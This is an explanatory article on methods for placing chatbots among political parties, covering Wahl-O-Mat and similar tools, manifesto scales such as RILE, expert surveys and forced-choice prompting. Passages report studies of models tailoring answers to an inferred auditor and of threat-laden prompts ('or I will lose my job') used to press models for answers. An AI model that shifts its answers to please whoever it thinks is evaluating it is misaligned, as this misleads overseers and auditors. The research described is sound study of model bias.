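# Placing language models among political parties with voting advice tools and manifesto scales

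## Voting advice tools, party scales and chatbots

Wahl-O-Mat is a German website that helps voters find the party closest to their views. Its edition for the 2021 federal election included the statement "Air traffic should be taxed higher". The Greens agreed, while the Free Democrats (FDP), a pro-market liberal party, disagreed. In *The political ideology of conversational AI*, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) put the same statement to ChatGPT within weeks of its release, and it answered "agree".

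On this policy, ChatGPT's output matches the position of the Greens. On another statement, which called for a general speed limit on motorways, ChatGPT disagreed, as the FDP did and the Greens did not. One match is weak evidence, but the matches over all 38 statements add up to a percentage for each party, called the agreement score, and the party with the highest score counts as nearest to the model. The method compares a party's official position, which the party wrote for the occasion, with a word or two of generated text. Researchers have repeated the exercise many times since 2023 with different questionnaires and models, and most of them have found the models closest to green and left parties.

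### Questionnaires for voters

Wahl-O-Mat is a German voting advice application (VAA), an online questionnaire that compares a user's answers on policy statements with the positions of parties or candidates. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A team of political scientists, education researchers, statisticians and young voters writes the statements with Germany's public agencies for civic education. Before the site opens, the parties choose "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" for each statement and may add a short justification. Users then answer the same statements, mark the ones that should count double, and pick the parties they want to compare themselves with. The site ranks those parties by how closely they match the user's answers.

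The Federal Agency for Civic Education (Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, bpb) operates Wahl-O-Mat. The first edition, for the 2002 federal election, had 27 statements and was used 3.6 million times, according to bpb's *Die Geschichte des Wahl-O-Mat*. The count was 21.3 million for the 2021 election and 26 million for the 2025 election, which bpb's press release *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich* (2025) announced as a record. Someone who goes through the questionnaire three times is counted three times, so the number of users is lower than these figures. Its reach is still large. The edition for the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, a state of about two million people, passed one million uses two days before the vote, according to bpb's press release *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht 1 Million Nutzungen* (2026).

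The German Wahl-O-Mat copies the Dutch StemWijzer, which dates from the 1990s, when its makers wanted to draw young people into politics. According to *Analysis of the 2025 Bundestag elections* (Tangian, 2025), StemWijzer went online in 1998, and similar sites followed in some fifteen European countries. ProDemos, a Dutch foundation for education about democracy, now runs StemWijzer, and the 2021 general election edition had 30 statements. Hartmann and colleagues put the total for StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat at more than 120 million users by the end of 2022, though this presumably counts uses rather than people.

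Smartvote, which the association Politools runs in Switzerland, matches voters with individual candidates as well as with parties. The candidates fill in the questionnaire themselves. In the data behind *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026), the candidates of the six main Swiss parties all answered the same 60 questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares chatbots' positions on Smartvote questions with their positions on real Swiss ballot proposals.

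All of these tools are designed for voters, who pay taxes and perhaps rent a flat in the country and will soon have to choose a party. The German agency describes the result as a first orientation, not a voting recommendation, and invites users to change the weights, revise their answers and read the parties' reasons. A chatbot test usually keeps only the statements, the answers and the arithmetic.

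A voting advice tool will calculate a nearest party for almost any set of answers, sincere or random. One of the few exceptions is a set of answers that are nearly all neutral. Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024), in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, could get no ranking from Wahl-O-Mat for the English answers of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, because nearly all of them were "neutral". A top-ranked party is therefore not in itself evidence that a model has a political lean. The evidence has to come from the size of the gaps between parties and from whether the same parties come out on top when someone repeats the test.

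### Left, right and the second dimension

Saying that a model is close to the Greens places it relative to one party, while calling it "left" requires a scale. A single scale is usually not enough to describe the positions of European parties.

The economic left-right dimension runs from redistribution, strong public services and higher taxes on the well-off to free markets, low taxes and a smaller state. The second dimension concerns how people should live and who belongs to the country, and covers issues such as abortion, minority rights, migration, policing and national identity. In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, a study of three chatbots and the 2025 election, Kurtulus and Kruspe call its two ends liberal-cosmopolitan and conservative-sovereigntist, and they count European integration as a further dimension. Other authors call much the same contrast "liberal" versus "authoritarian".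 In this literature, "authoritarian" means favouring order, obedience and firm policing, and does not imply that a party wants a dictatorship.

The answers that the German parties gave to Wahl-O-Mat in 2025, which Tangian tabulates, show why a single line is not enough.

| Party | Raise the top rate of income tax | Turn back asylum seekers who arrive through another EU state | Let police use facial recognition at stations |
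|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke (the Left), democratic socialist | agree | disagree | disagree |
| SPD, social democratic | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Greens, ecological and progressive | agree | disagree | disagree |
| BSW, founded in 2024 largely by former Left politicians | agree | agree | neutral |
| FDP, market liberal | disagree | agree | disagree |
| CDU/CSU, Christian democratic | disagree | agree | agree |
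| AfD, far right | disagree | agree | agree |

BSW sides with the Greens on tax and with the AfD on asylum. The FDP sides with the CDU/CSU on tax and with the Left on facial recognition. Placing these parties on one line means ignoring some of their disagreements. Some VAAs therefore show users a two-dimensional map. Kieskompas, which the Free University of Amsterdam developed in 2006, has one axis from left to right and another from conservative to progressive.

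Political scientists often measure the second dimension on a scale called GAL-TAN, which runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Experts rate parties on it in regular surveys. A rival method, the RILE score, counts left and right statements in party manifestos. The green part of GAL-TAN can affect where a chatbot is placed. For example, a higher tax on flights is both an economic and a green measure, so a model that agrees with it may move left on the first axis, towards GAL on the second, or both, depending on how the researcher classifies the statement. Many early chatbot studies used the Political Compass, an online test not tied to any particular country. It has an economic axis and a social axis from "libertarian" to "authoritarian", with no green end.

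The word "libertarian" can cause confusion in this literature because it means different things in American usage and on European party scales. Americans mostly use it for people who want the state out of both the economy and private life. On the European scales it refers only to social and cultural positions, so "left-libertarian" means economically left and socially liberal. A left-libertarian might support a higher minimum wage, dual citizenship and legal abortion. Someone who is socially liberal but wants free markets is on the economic right of these scales, and among the larger German parties the FDP comes closest to that position.

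Even studies of German parties use "libertarian" differently. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) calls the Greens "center-left, libertarian" and the FDP "right, liberal". Dormuth and colleagues call the FDP "center-right and libertarian", using the word in its American sense. In the finding that chatbots are "left-libertarian", the term describes a position like that of the Greens.

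### What a language model does with a statement

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web. The model predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its predictions slightly better. After enough training, the model can continue almost any kind of text in a fitting style, including a Green leaflet or an AfD speech. It is still a poor assistant at this stage, because it may follow a question with more questions, as lists of questions are common on the web.

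A second stage, instruction tuning, trains the model to answer questions. For the first ChatGPT, human trainers wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. People then ranked alternative answers by quality, a second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI used its scores to train ChatGPT to give answers that people were likely to rank highly. The studies that place models among parties work almost entirely with instruction-tuned models. When such a model answers "agree" to a tax on flights, the web text, the trainers' examples and the rankers' preferences could each have influenced the answer, and we can't tell from the answer alone how much each contributed.

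The answers also vary by chance. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it draws one. If "agree" has a probability of 70% and "disagree" 30%, ten runs with the same statement will yield about seven agreements, and a researcher who asks only once could record either answer. A setting called "temperature" controls how much chance enters. At zero the software should always take the most likely token, though small variations can remain in practice. Kurtulus and Kruspe set the temperature to zero and still put each statement to each model 100 times. Over five runs by Dormuth and colleagues, GPT-4o's agreement with the SPD had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, while its agreement with the Left had one of 11.8 points, which is enough to change which party comes first.

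A system prompt is a text that a chatbot's operator places ahead of the conversation and that the user normally never sees. It can set a role, a tone and limits on what the model will discuss. People who use a chatbot's website get the company's system prompt, but researchers who use the same model through its programming interface can write their own. Rettenberger and colleagues used "You are an honest bot who evaluates political statements with your opinion." Exler and colleagues used nearly the same sentence a year later. Few ordinary users would start a conversation that way, so these two studies describe the models under an instruction to have opinions.

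### Answers and opinions

Without an instruction to play a role, chatbots often deny having political views. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT, when asked directly, replies that it is a language model and holds no particular views, political or otherwise, although questionnaires consistently find a left lean in its answers. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 similarly told Dormuth and colleagues that it was neutral because an AI cannot give personal opinions. When they added the sentence "Assume the role of a voter", it gave answers that matched the SPD at 86% and the Greens at 85%.

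It is hard to say whose position those figures describe, because the prompt did not specify which voter the model should play. The model may have given its default answers, with the role only lifting a restriction on discussing politics. Or it may have guessed what a typical German voter, or a typical Wahl-O-Mat user, would say. The agreement scores cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

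We expect a person's opinion to stay the same across languages, to fit with their reasons, and to show up in what they do. Rettenberger and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B was neutral on nearly everything in English but took a side on most statements in German. Other models have been more consistent. When Hartmann and colleagues reworded or reordered the questions, the Greens remained the first ChatGPT's closest match, at times tied with the Left. An answer may therefore reflect a fairly stable tendency in what a model writes, but it may also reflect the role in the prompt, the language, or chance. A single run through the questionnaire cannot separate these, so "the model agrees" is most safely read as meaning that the model produced the word "agree" under certain conditions.

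The results have nonetheless been very similar. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) lists tests from the first two months of 2023 that all put ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass, well away from the centre. The tests are not fully independent, since one of them, a student thesis, took its Compass results from another. All of them also restricted the model to a fixed set of answers. They left later researchers to work out what the repeated left-libertarian placements show about the models, and how much the placements depend on how the questions are asked.

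## Choosing the yardstick: party answers, manifestos, expert ratings or votes

Before putting any statement to a chatbot, a researcher has to choose a source for the party positions. Parties can state them directly, as they do for Wahl-O-Mat. The researcher can also work them out from manifestos, take them from a survey of political scientists, or look up how each party voted in parliament. These sources sometimes give different positions for the same party, so the choice can change which parties a model appears closest to.

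The Political Compass turns answers to 62 propositions into a point on a map without using party positions. The website also shows parties on this map at election times, but its makers place them there, and they have not published the weights that turn answers into coordinates. They also chose the centre of the map, which may not be near the middle of any real parliament. A point "left of centre" on the Compass could therefore be to the left of every party in a country, or to the right of half of them.

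### Answers from the parties

Parties and models answer the same Wahl-O-Mat statements, so researchers can compare them without interpreting a longer text. The parties' answers are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

A party fills in the questionnaire shortly before an election and knows that voters will see the result, so it has a reason to seem closer to public opinion than it is. "Neutral" is also a convenient answer for a party whose position is unpopular or whose members disagree.

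Some VAAs therefore do not rely on the parties alone. For Kieskompas, the Dutch tool with the two-axis map, researchers work out each party's position from its manifesto and other sources, such as its website and its leaders' statements. The parties also answer the questionnaire themselves, and where the two sets of answers differ, the researchers ask the party for evidence. EU&I, which the European University Institute in Florence runs for European Parliament elections, follows much the same procedure. This makes it harder for parties to misreport their positions and lets the tool include parties that never reply. But when a manifesto does not mention the subject of a statement, the researchers have to infer the party's answer from less direct evidence. A chatbot test that uses Kieskompas positions partly compares the model with the judgement of political scientists, even though the questionnaire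 looks much like Wahl-O-Mat's.

### Choosing the statements

Wahl-O-Mat's editorial team drafts far more statements than it needs, sends them to the parties and makes the final selection after the parties have answered. It looks for statements that matter in the campaign and cover a range of subjects. The statements also have to divide the parties, because one that every party supports would not help anyone choose.

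The questionnaire therefore leaves out most of what the parties agree on. If a model has an agreement score of 50% with the CDU/CSU, the two disagree about half of the disputed issues the editors selected, not about half of politics.

The mix of subjects in a questionnaire can also change which party a model is closest to, even if the model's rate of agreement with each party on each subject stays the same. Suppose a model agrees with the FDP on 70% of economic statements and 20% of environmental ones, and with the Greens on 40% and 90%. On a questionnaire with 20 statements of each kind, the model matches the Greens on 26 out of 40 (65%) and the FDP on 18 (45%). With 30 economic and 10 environmental statements, it matches the FDP on 23 (57.5%) and the Greens on 21 (52.5%).

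The editors choose topical statements, so the mix of subjects changes from one election to the next. A model may appear to move towards the Greens between two editions of Wahl-O-Mat only because the later one has more statements about the climate. A statement may also refer to a bill or court ruling more recent than the model's training text, in which case the model's answer rests on a guess about the dispute.

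Most tools use between about 20 and 75 statements. EU&I had 22 in 2019, Wahl-O-Mat usually has 38, and the long version of Smartvote for Swiss national elections has 75. If the score is simply the share of matching answers, one answer is worth 4.5 percentage points on EU&I, 2.6 on Wahl-O-Mat and 1.3 on Smartvote. Changing one answer can shift the gap between two parties by twice as much. If a model switches from "agree" to "disagree" on a Wahl-O-Mat statement that divides the Greens and the SPD, one party gains 2.6 points and the other loses 2.6, enough to erase a five-point lead.

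### Expert ratings and recorded votes

Political scientists often measure party positions by surveying experts. The best-known such survey in Europe is the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), in which country specialists rate parties on left-right, GAL-TAN and other scales. It started in 1999 with 14 West European countries, according to *Machine Learning and Statistical Approaches to Measuring Similarity of Political Parties* (Boratyn, Brzyski and colleagues, 2023). The experts can draw on everything they know, including manifestos, speeches and a party's record in government. But they generally get no instructions on what would make a party a 3 or a 7, and Boratyn and colleagues list bias and misperception among the risks. Experts also can't reliably rate parties as they were decades ago.

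The experts rate only parties, so a researcher needs a way to link their ratings to a language model. One option is to ask the model the survey's own scale questions. Another is to find the parties whose answers resemble the model's and use those parties' ratings.

*How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge* (Ecker, Jenny and colleagues, 2021) checks expert ratings and manifesto scores against the positions members of parliament gave themselves on the same kind of scale. About 1,400 members took part in 2007 and 1,100 in 2009, and the comparison covered 131 parties in 17 EU countries. On left-right, the politicians and the experts agreed with each other more than either did with the manifestos. On European integration, neither the expert ratings nor the manifesto scores were clearly better.

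The manifesto scores also made parties look more moderate than the other sources did. One likely reason is coding error. If a party is at the far end of a scale, a coder who misreads its sentences can only move it towards the middle. In a chatbot test, this would bring far-left and far-right parties closer to the centre, so a moderately left model could look more extreme by comparison.

Votes in parliament show what a party did when a decision was due. They far outnumber the statements in a VAA, and nobody selected them to help voters choose. A researcher can give a model the text of a motion, ask whether it would vote for or against, and compare the answer with the parties' votes, which can then be mapped onto expert scales. But parties do not vote only on the merits of a proposal. A governing party votes for compromises negotiated with its coalition partners, and an opposition party may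 reject a bill that it would have supported in government. A model has no coalition partners, so some of its disagreement with a governing party's votes will be with the coalition's compromises rather than the party's own position.

Boratyn and colleagues, who studied Polish parties from 2001 to 2019, concluded that no objectively correct measure of party similarity exists, so they compared several imperfect ones. The same approach makes sense for chatbots. If a model's answers are close to both the Greens' own answers and their votes, the match is unlikely to be due to the quirks of one source.

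### How manifesto coding works

The Manifesto Project has collected party manifestos since the late 1970s and now covers more than 1,000 parties in over 50 countries. It treats the manifesto as the only authoritative statement of a whole party's policies. Trained coders turn each manifesto into numbers.

*Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts* (Lowe, Benoit and colleagues, 2011) describes the procedure for coding manifestos. A coder first divides the text into "quasi-sentences", each making one policy statement. A quasi-sentence may be a whole sentence or part of one, so "we will cut taxes and hire more police officers" becomes two. The coder then assigns each quasi-sentence to exactly one of 56 categories in seven broad domains, such as "Economy" or "Political System". Newer versions of the scheme add subcategories, which bring the total to 143. Finally, the project divides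 the count in each category by the number of quasi-sentences in the whole manifesto.

Some categories come in pairs, such as "Military: Positive" and "Military: Negative", and others have no opposite. Ceron, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) point out in *Additive manifesto decomposition* that peace has only one category because no party is against it. This fits the theory behind the scheme, that parties rarely take opposite sides and mostly compete by talking more about the issues on which voters trust them. The definitions show the scheme's age. In the Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025), the German example of a foreign country with a special relationship is East Germany.

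The project's left-right score, RILE, uses 26 of the categories. Thirteen count as right, including support for free markets, the military, traditional morality, and law and order. Another thirteen count as left, including market regulation, welfare expansion, peace and support for labour groups. With R right statements, L left statements and N statements in total,

RILE = 100 × (R − L) / N.

The score can range from −100 to +100, but most manifestos fall between −50 and +50. N includes every statement, even those that fit no category.

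Ceron and colleagues give one coded sentence from each of six German parties' 2021 manifestos. The last column of the table adds how each category counts in RILE.

| Party | What the sentence is about | Category | Counts in RILE as |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | equality before the law | Equality: Positive | neither |
| CDU | commitment to NATO's 2% spending target | Military: Positive | right |
| FDP | a lean and modern state | Government and Administrative Efficiency | neither |
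| SPD | alternatives to the big online platforms | Market Regulation | left |
| Greens | strict monitoring of storage and shipments | Law and Order: Positive | right |
| Die Linke | an end to benefit sanctions | Labour Groups: Positive | left |

The Green sentence counts as right and the AfD sentence does not count at all. Such oddities matter less over hundreds of sentences, but some come from the scale itself. Its 26 categories leave out "Environmental Protection" but include "Freedom and Human Rights", which counts as right. A text mainly about the climate and human rights, as a Green manifesto or a chatbot's essay might be, could therefore score near zero or even positive.

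### Criticisms of RILE and the log ratio

A hypothetical manifesto has 200 coded statements, of which 60 are left, 30 are right and 110 are neither. The left share is 30% and the right share is 15%, so RILE is 15 − 30 = −15.

If the party adds 100 statements about the environment and efficient administration, the total rises to 300, the left and right shares fall to 20% and 10%, and RILE becomes −10, even though the party's positions have not changed. Lowe and colleagues consider this a basic flaw, because a party that talks more about other subjects appears to move to the centre. Kim and Fording had proposed dividing by R + L instead of N. This gives −0.33 for both versions of the invented manifesto, but any text with no right statements gets −1, whether it has two left statements or two hundred.

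The alternative from Lowe and colleagues is the logarithm of the ratio of right to left statements:

log ratio = ln((R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5)).

The added halves keep the formula defined when one of the counts is zero. For the invented manifesto the result is ln(30.5 / 60.5) ≈ −0.68, with or without the extra 100 statements. The logarithm also reduces the effect of repetition. If a party had 50 sentences for European integration and 20 against, one more sentence against would hardly change a reader's impression, but it would be noticeable if the party had only 10 for and 4 against. The log ratio likewise changes less in the first case than in the second.

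A log ratio of zero means only that left and right statements are equally frequent, not that a party is in the political centre. Lowe and colleagues suggest taking the average or median party in the election as the centre. A chatbot's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of the parties in a given country.

Ecker and colleagues describe the log ratio as the de facto standard in research on party positions, though RILE remains in wide use. If a researcher keeps RILE's 26 categories, the log ratio still mixes economic and cultural statements in a single number. Trastulli, in *Two is better than one?*, questions this assumption of one left-right dimension. RILE scores also show parties changing places in the left-right order from election to election, which Flentje, König and Marbach (2017), in *Replication data for: Assessing the validity of the manifesto common space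 scores*, call implausible.

### Placing a chatbot on a manifesto scale

Neither formula can be applied to an answer of "agree". To get a RILE score, a model has to write political text, and the researcher's instructions will affect the score. If the prompt asks for an election manifesto, the model may write a typical one. If it asks for a paragraph on each of 38 Wahl-O-Mat topics, the researcher has decided how much space each topic gets. RILE largely measures how much space a text gives to each subject, so in that case the score partly reflects the prompt.

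Measures of emphasis and agreement can also place the same model differently. A model might agree with every proposed tax increase but, when asked for a manifesto, write mostly about policing, defence and human rights. Its agreement scores would place it near the left parties, while its RILE score would be on the right.

Chatbots also tend to hedge when they write about politics. The table shows what this does to the scores of some invented texts.

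| Invented text | Left | Right | Neither | RILE | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto from the example above | 60 | 30 | 110 | −15 | −0.68 |
| Hedged text with few policy statements | 6 | 3 | 191 | −1.5 | −0.62 |
| The hedged text with one more right statement | 6 | 4 | 191 | −1.0 | −0.37 |
| Text that gives both sides equal space | 45 | 45 | 110 | 0 | 0 |

RILE scores the hedged text almost at zero, although the text's few policy statements lean left as clearly as those in the manifesto. The log ratio shows this lean, but it is calculated from only nine statements, and adding one more can move it nearly halfway to zero. The text that gives both sides equal space scores zero on both measures, regardless of how the model would have answered a questionnaire.

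A coder also has to decide how to treat a sentence such as "supporters argue that rent controls protect tenants". A manifesto normally states the party's own views, but a chatbot may only be reporting someone else's. Benoit, Laver and colleagues (2012), in *How to scale coded text units without bias*, warn of serious error when researchers code other party documents as if they were manifestos, and a chatbot's essay is even less like a manifesto than those documents are. They recommend the log ratio as an immediate improvement, but it doesn't show whether the model endorses a sentence.

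Two studies have used manifesto material on chatbots without calculating a RILE score. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, adapted the manifesto categories into 61 tags for describing people. For instance, they added attitudes to China and Russia and separated people who fight corruption from people involved in it. They then used GPT-4 to assign tags to 3,991 politically relevant people from recent history, based on each person's English Wikipedia summary. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American surveillance, received "Freedom and Human Rights" and "United States: Negative", among others.

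The researchers then asked 19 models, in up to six languages, to "tell me about" each person. In a new conversation, they gave each model its own description and had it rate the writer's probable opinion of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The average rating of everyone with a given tag shows how favourably a model writes about people associated with that idea.

This method avoids some of the problems with RILE. The model writes the kind of text that users ask for, and the researchers choose the subjects, so it does not matter how much space the model would have given them. The method is good for comparing models, and Buyl and colleagues used it to argue that models reflect their developers' views, but it doesn't place a model among parties. A warm description of an environmental campaigner is weaker evidence than support for an environmental policy, because the model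 may be repeating the tone of the campaigner's obituaries. The researchers also acknowledge that tagging people only from English summaries may introduce a Western bias.

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, used manifesto sentences as training material. They trained three models to fill in blanked-out parts of party manifestos and to do other exercises, such as ranking political statements. They aimed to create versions of each model at five positions on the American spectrum, from progressive left to conservative right. They then tested these versions with political questionnaires, rankings and simulated votes on bills in Congress. The training moved the models towards the intended positions, while telling a model in the prompt which ideology to adopt added little. Filling gaps in manifestos can therefore help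 to give a model a political position, but the experiment did not use this method to find out where ordinary chatbots stand.

### Language models as coders

Coding by hand is slow, and placing twenty chatbots on RILE would mean coding thousands of sentences. Researchers have therefore tested whether a language model can do the coding.

In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2024) asked a model to place one sentence at a time on a scale, instead of using the manifesto categories. They then averaged the answers, leaving out sentences that the model judged irrelevant. For 18 British manifestos, the best models' results correlated above 0.90 with coding by political scientists on both economic and social policy. Submitting a whole manifesto at once worked less well. Rating 900 tweets by American politicians cost $1.50 with GPT-4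 and £1,626 with human raters.

Reproducing RILE itself has been harder for models without special training. In *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, Golub and Padó (2026) trained text classifiers on 1,005 manifestos from 2000 to 2018 and tested them on 147 later ones. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the parties in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The best classifier reached 0.88 on RILE, and the best result on a GAL-TAN score calculated from the same manifestos was 0.84. Olmo 3 7B, a small general-purpose model, reached 0.67 on RILE and 0.53 on GAL-TAN with a simple prompt and no extra training. A larger model with better instructions would probably do better, but they did not test one.

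Even the good classifiers labelled more than 30% of the left, right, GAL and TAN sentences as something else, usually "Other". The errors largely cancelled out in the ranking, but the scores came out too close to zero. A chatbot that writes cautiously and a classifier that misses faint political statements would both push the result to the centre, and a researcher could easily mistake this for neutrality.

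In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (November 2026), Corti and Siraj had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election, sentence by sentence. For the 25 parties they could compare with CHES, the scores' rank correlation with the expert ratings was 0.82 on environmental protection and 0.86 on climate change. Corti and Siraj scored a party's position separately from how much attention it gave the subject, and on climate change the two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.11. A party that talks a lot about climate policy may be attacking it, which is a good reason to ask about position directly rather than infer it from emphasis.

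The models got the order of the parties mostly right, but they rated the parties as greener than the experts did, by 0.74 points on environmental protection and 0.83 on climate change on a scale from 0 to 5. Corti and Siraj think this is mainly because manifestos promise more than parties deliver. That explanation can't be complete, since the three models were given the same sentences and their gaps from the experts on climate change still ranged from 0.51 points for Claude to 1.12. A researcher who used one of these models to grade a chatbot's essay and compared the grade with the experts' ratings of parties might find the chatbot greener than it is. The comparison is fairer if the same grader scores both the chatbot's text and the manifestos.

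The three models also differed on which sentences were relevant. GPT-4o marked about 4% as on topic, Claude 23% and Gemini 25%. The instructions told the models to ignore party identity, but each batch of sentences came with the party's name, so some of the agreement with the experts may reflect what the models had learned about the parties in training. Corti and Siraj plan to repeat the test without the names. A chatbot's essay comes with no party name, so a grader might do worse on it than on these manifestos.

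Using several models does not remove errors they share. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, had nine models from eight developers rate parties and public figures in the Middle East and North Africa. Their agreement was high (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the models learned from overlapping text and may share a bias that no statistic calculated from their ratings alone would reveal. In a small pilot, having a single model rate from cited documents changed its ratings more than switching to another model did. Gara also insists on distinguishing a blank from a zero, because a party that has nothing to do with a question is not at its midpoint. Likewise, a chatbot that avoids a subject has not taken a middle position on it.

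The risk of shared errors is greatest when one model grades another's political text. If both learned to treat a certain view of minority rights as ordinary decency, the first will write it into its essay and the second will code it as "Other". The essay then looks neutral, and adding a third model with the same habits would only add false confidence. Human coders have biases too, and even trained manifesto coders misclassify a fair number of sentences, but their mistakes are less likely to coincide with the model's. Researchers could check for shared errors by mixing a few hundred chatbot sentences with sentences from real manifestos, removing all names, and having people of different political views code them independently. If the human and machine codes differ more on the chatbot sentences than on the manifesto sentences, a high correlation with experts on manifestos does not guarantee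 that the chatbot's score is right.

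## Asking for an answer: forced choice, neutral answers and refusals

Free text is hard to code, so most researchers have the model pick its answer from a list. In this format, known as forced choice, the instructions allow only the listed answers, such as "agree" or "disagree", and no comment or refusal. Wahl-O-Mat users also pick from a list, but they come to the site to give their opinions. Chatbots often reply that they have no opinions, so the researcher has to decide how hard to press for an answer and what to record if the model still gives none.

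### How a prompt presses for a stance

Exler and colleagues followed the system prompt that asks an "honest bot" for its opinion with a statement from the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat and this instruction: "Do you agree? Answer with: 'Yes', 'Neutral' or 'No'. Never explain yourself!" The system prompt makes it harder for the model to reply that it has no opinion, and the ban on explanations makes it harder to add that the answer depends on the cost. The models also had to put the answer between two tags, because DeepSeek R1 writes a long passage of reasoning first. When a reply did not fit the format, Exler and colleagues coded it by hand.

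This prompt allows "Neutral", but Smartvote offers only "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no". *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* kept that scale and told each model to reply with one of the four answers and nothing else. The Political Compass has no neutral answer either. On these questionnaires, a model that is evenly split between agreeing and disagreeing must still choose a side, and its recorded answer looks the same as if it had a clear lean.

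When a neutral answer is available, models differ in how much they use it. Simplescaling S1, a low-cost reasoning model in the test by Exler and colleagues, gave 21 neutral answers to the 38 German statements and none to the English translations. A prompt without "Neutral" would have hidden this difference. The 21 answers are harder to interpret. A voter who chooses "neutral" may favour a compromise, know too little or not care, and a model may produce the word because it is the safest of the three options. Wahl-O-Mat's formula treats every neutral answer as a position halfway between agreement and disagreement, which brings a neutral respondent closer to some parties than to others.

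The list of answers may affect what a model writes. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 30 strongly partisan questions from an American opinion survey and asked them to describe the person most likely to be asking. Of the 353 descriptions, 94% were of a researcher, a pollster or someone similar, and 91% mentioned the multiple-choice format as the clue. The models also predicted that this person would favour left-leaning answers. A model that adapts its answers to the person asking (sycophancy) could therefore give a more left-leaning answer to a questionnaire than to an ordinary user. The descriptions alone don't prove this, since the models produced them only because the researchers asked for them.

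### One conversation or many, one run or a hundred

A voter sees the whole questionnaire and can go back to change an answer that no longer fits. Researchers can imitate this by putting all the statements into one conversation, but then early answers may influence later ones. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) instead sends each Political Compass proposition in a separate request with no history. This prevents question order, or a tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers, from affecting the results, but it is less like how a person fills in the form.

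Running one prompt many times averages out chance, but it captures only part of the variation in a model's answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) splits the variance of a model's Compass coordinate into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each prompt + variance between the prompts' averages.

Suppose a researcher words the instructions in two ways and runs each version many times. A model's agreement score with the Greens averages 70% with the first wording and 60% with the second, and the runs have a standard deviation of 2 points in both cases. The variance within each wording is 4 and the variance between them is 25, so wording accounts for 25/29, or 86%, of the total variance. Running only the first wording a hundred times would give a very precise estimate of 70%, but the researcher wouldn't learn that the second gives 60%.

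### What happened when researchers stopped forcing

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of forced choice. They first searched the literature up to February 2024 and found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass to a language model. Ten of these used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four answers. Some of the researchers described this as a way to bring out a model's true leanings. Röttger and colleagues disagreed, arguing that if a model takes no side by default, the side it picks under pressure is poor evidence of its leanings.

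In January 2024, ten models received all 62 propositions. The prompt asked for the model's opinion and listed the four answers, but did not tell the model to choose one. Two versions of Mistral 7B, a small French model, gave a valid answer to 75.8% and 71.0% of the propositions. The figure was 45.2% for Llama 2 13B and 6.5% for Llama 2 7B. One version of GPT-3.5 gave a single valid answer, while the other version, both versions of GPT-4 and Zephyr gave none. Most earlier studies had tested only GPT models, so their results came almost entirely from answers that these models gave only when pressed.

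Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95% the model wrote that it could not hold an opinion, but only 6% were refusals to engage with the proposition. In 63% the model set out arguments for both sides, and in 22% it argued for one side. The one-sided replies express a political position that the Compass cannot score. Adding "neutral" to the list of answers would not have solved the problem, because many of the replies were too varied to fit any short list.

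Next they added instructions of increasing force. The first told the model to answer only with the label, and the second added that it had to pick one of the four options. The third added "or I will lose my job", and the fourth also threatened the death of the user's grandmother. One Mistral model gave 100% valid answers under all four instructions. The GPT-3.5 models gave at least 80.6% valid answers, whereas GPT-4 gave almost none whatever the threat. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the threats were added.

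This experiment counted valid answers but did not compare their political direction. It shows that the wording of the pressure determines which models a study can include. A study that used the lost-job wording would have included GPT-3.5 but lost most of Llama 2's answers, and readers might not have known why. Röttger and colleagues also varied the opening question but kept the pressure constant, and the models' positions on the Compass moved considerably.

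Their last experiment replaced the list of answer options with free text. It used the two models that had complied best, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, and ten prompts, such as a request for a personal blog post giving an opinion on the proposition. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. In a sample of 200 texts, its labels matched those of human readers for all of GPT-3.5's texts and 99% of Mistral's. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition.

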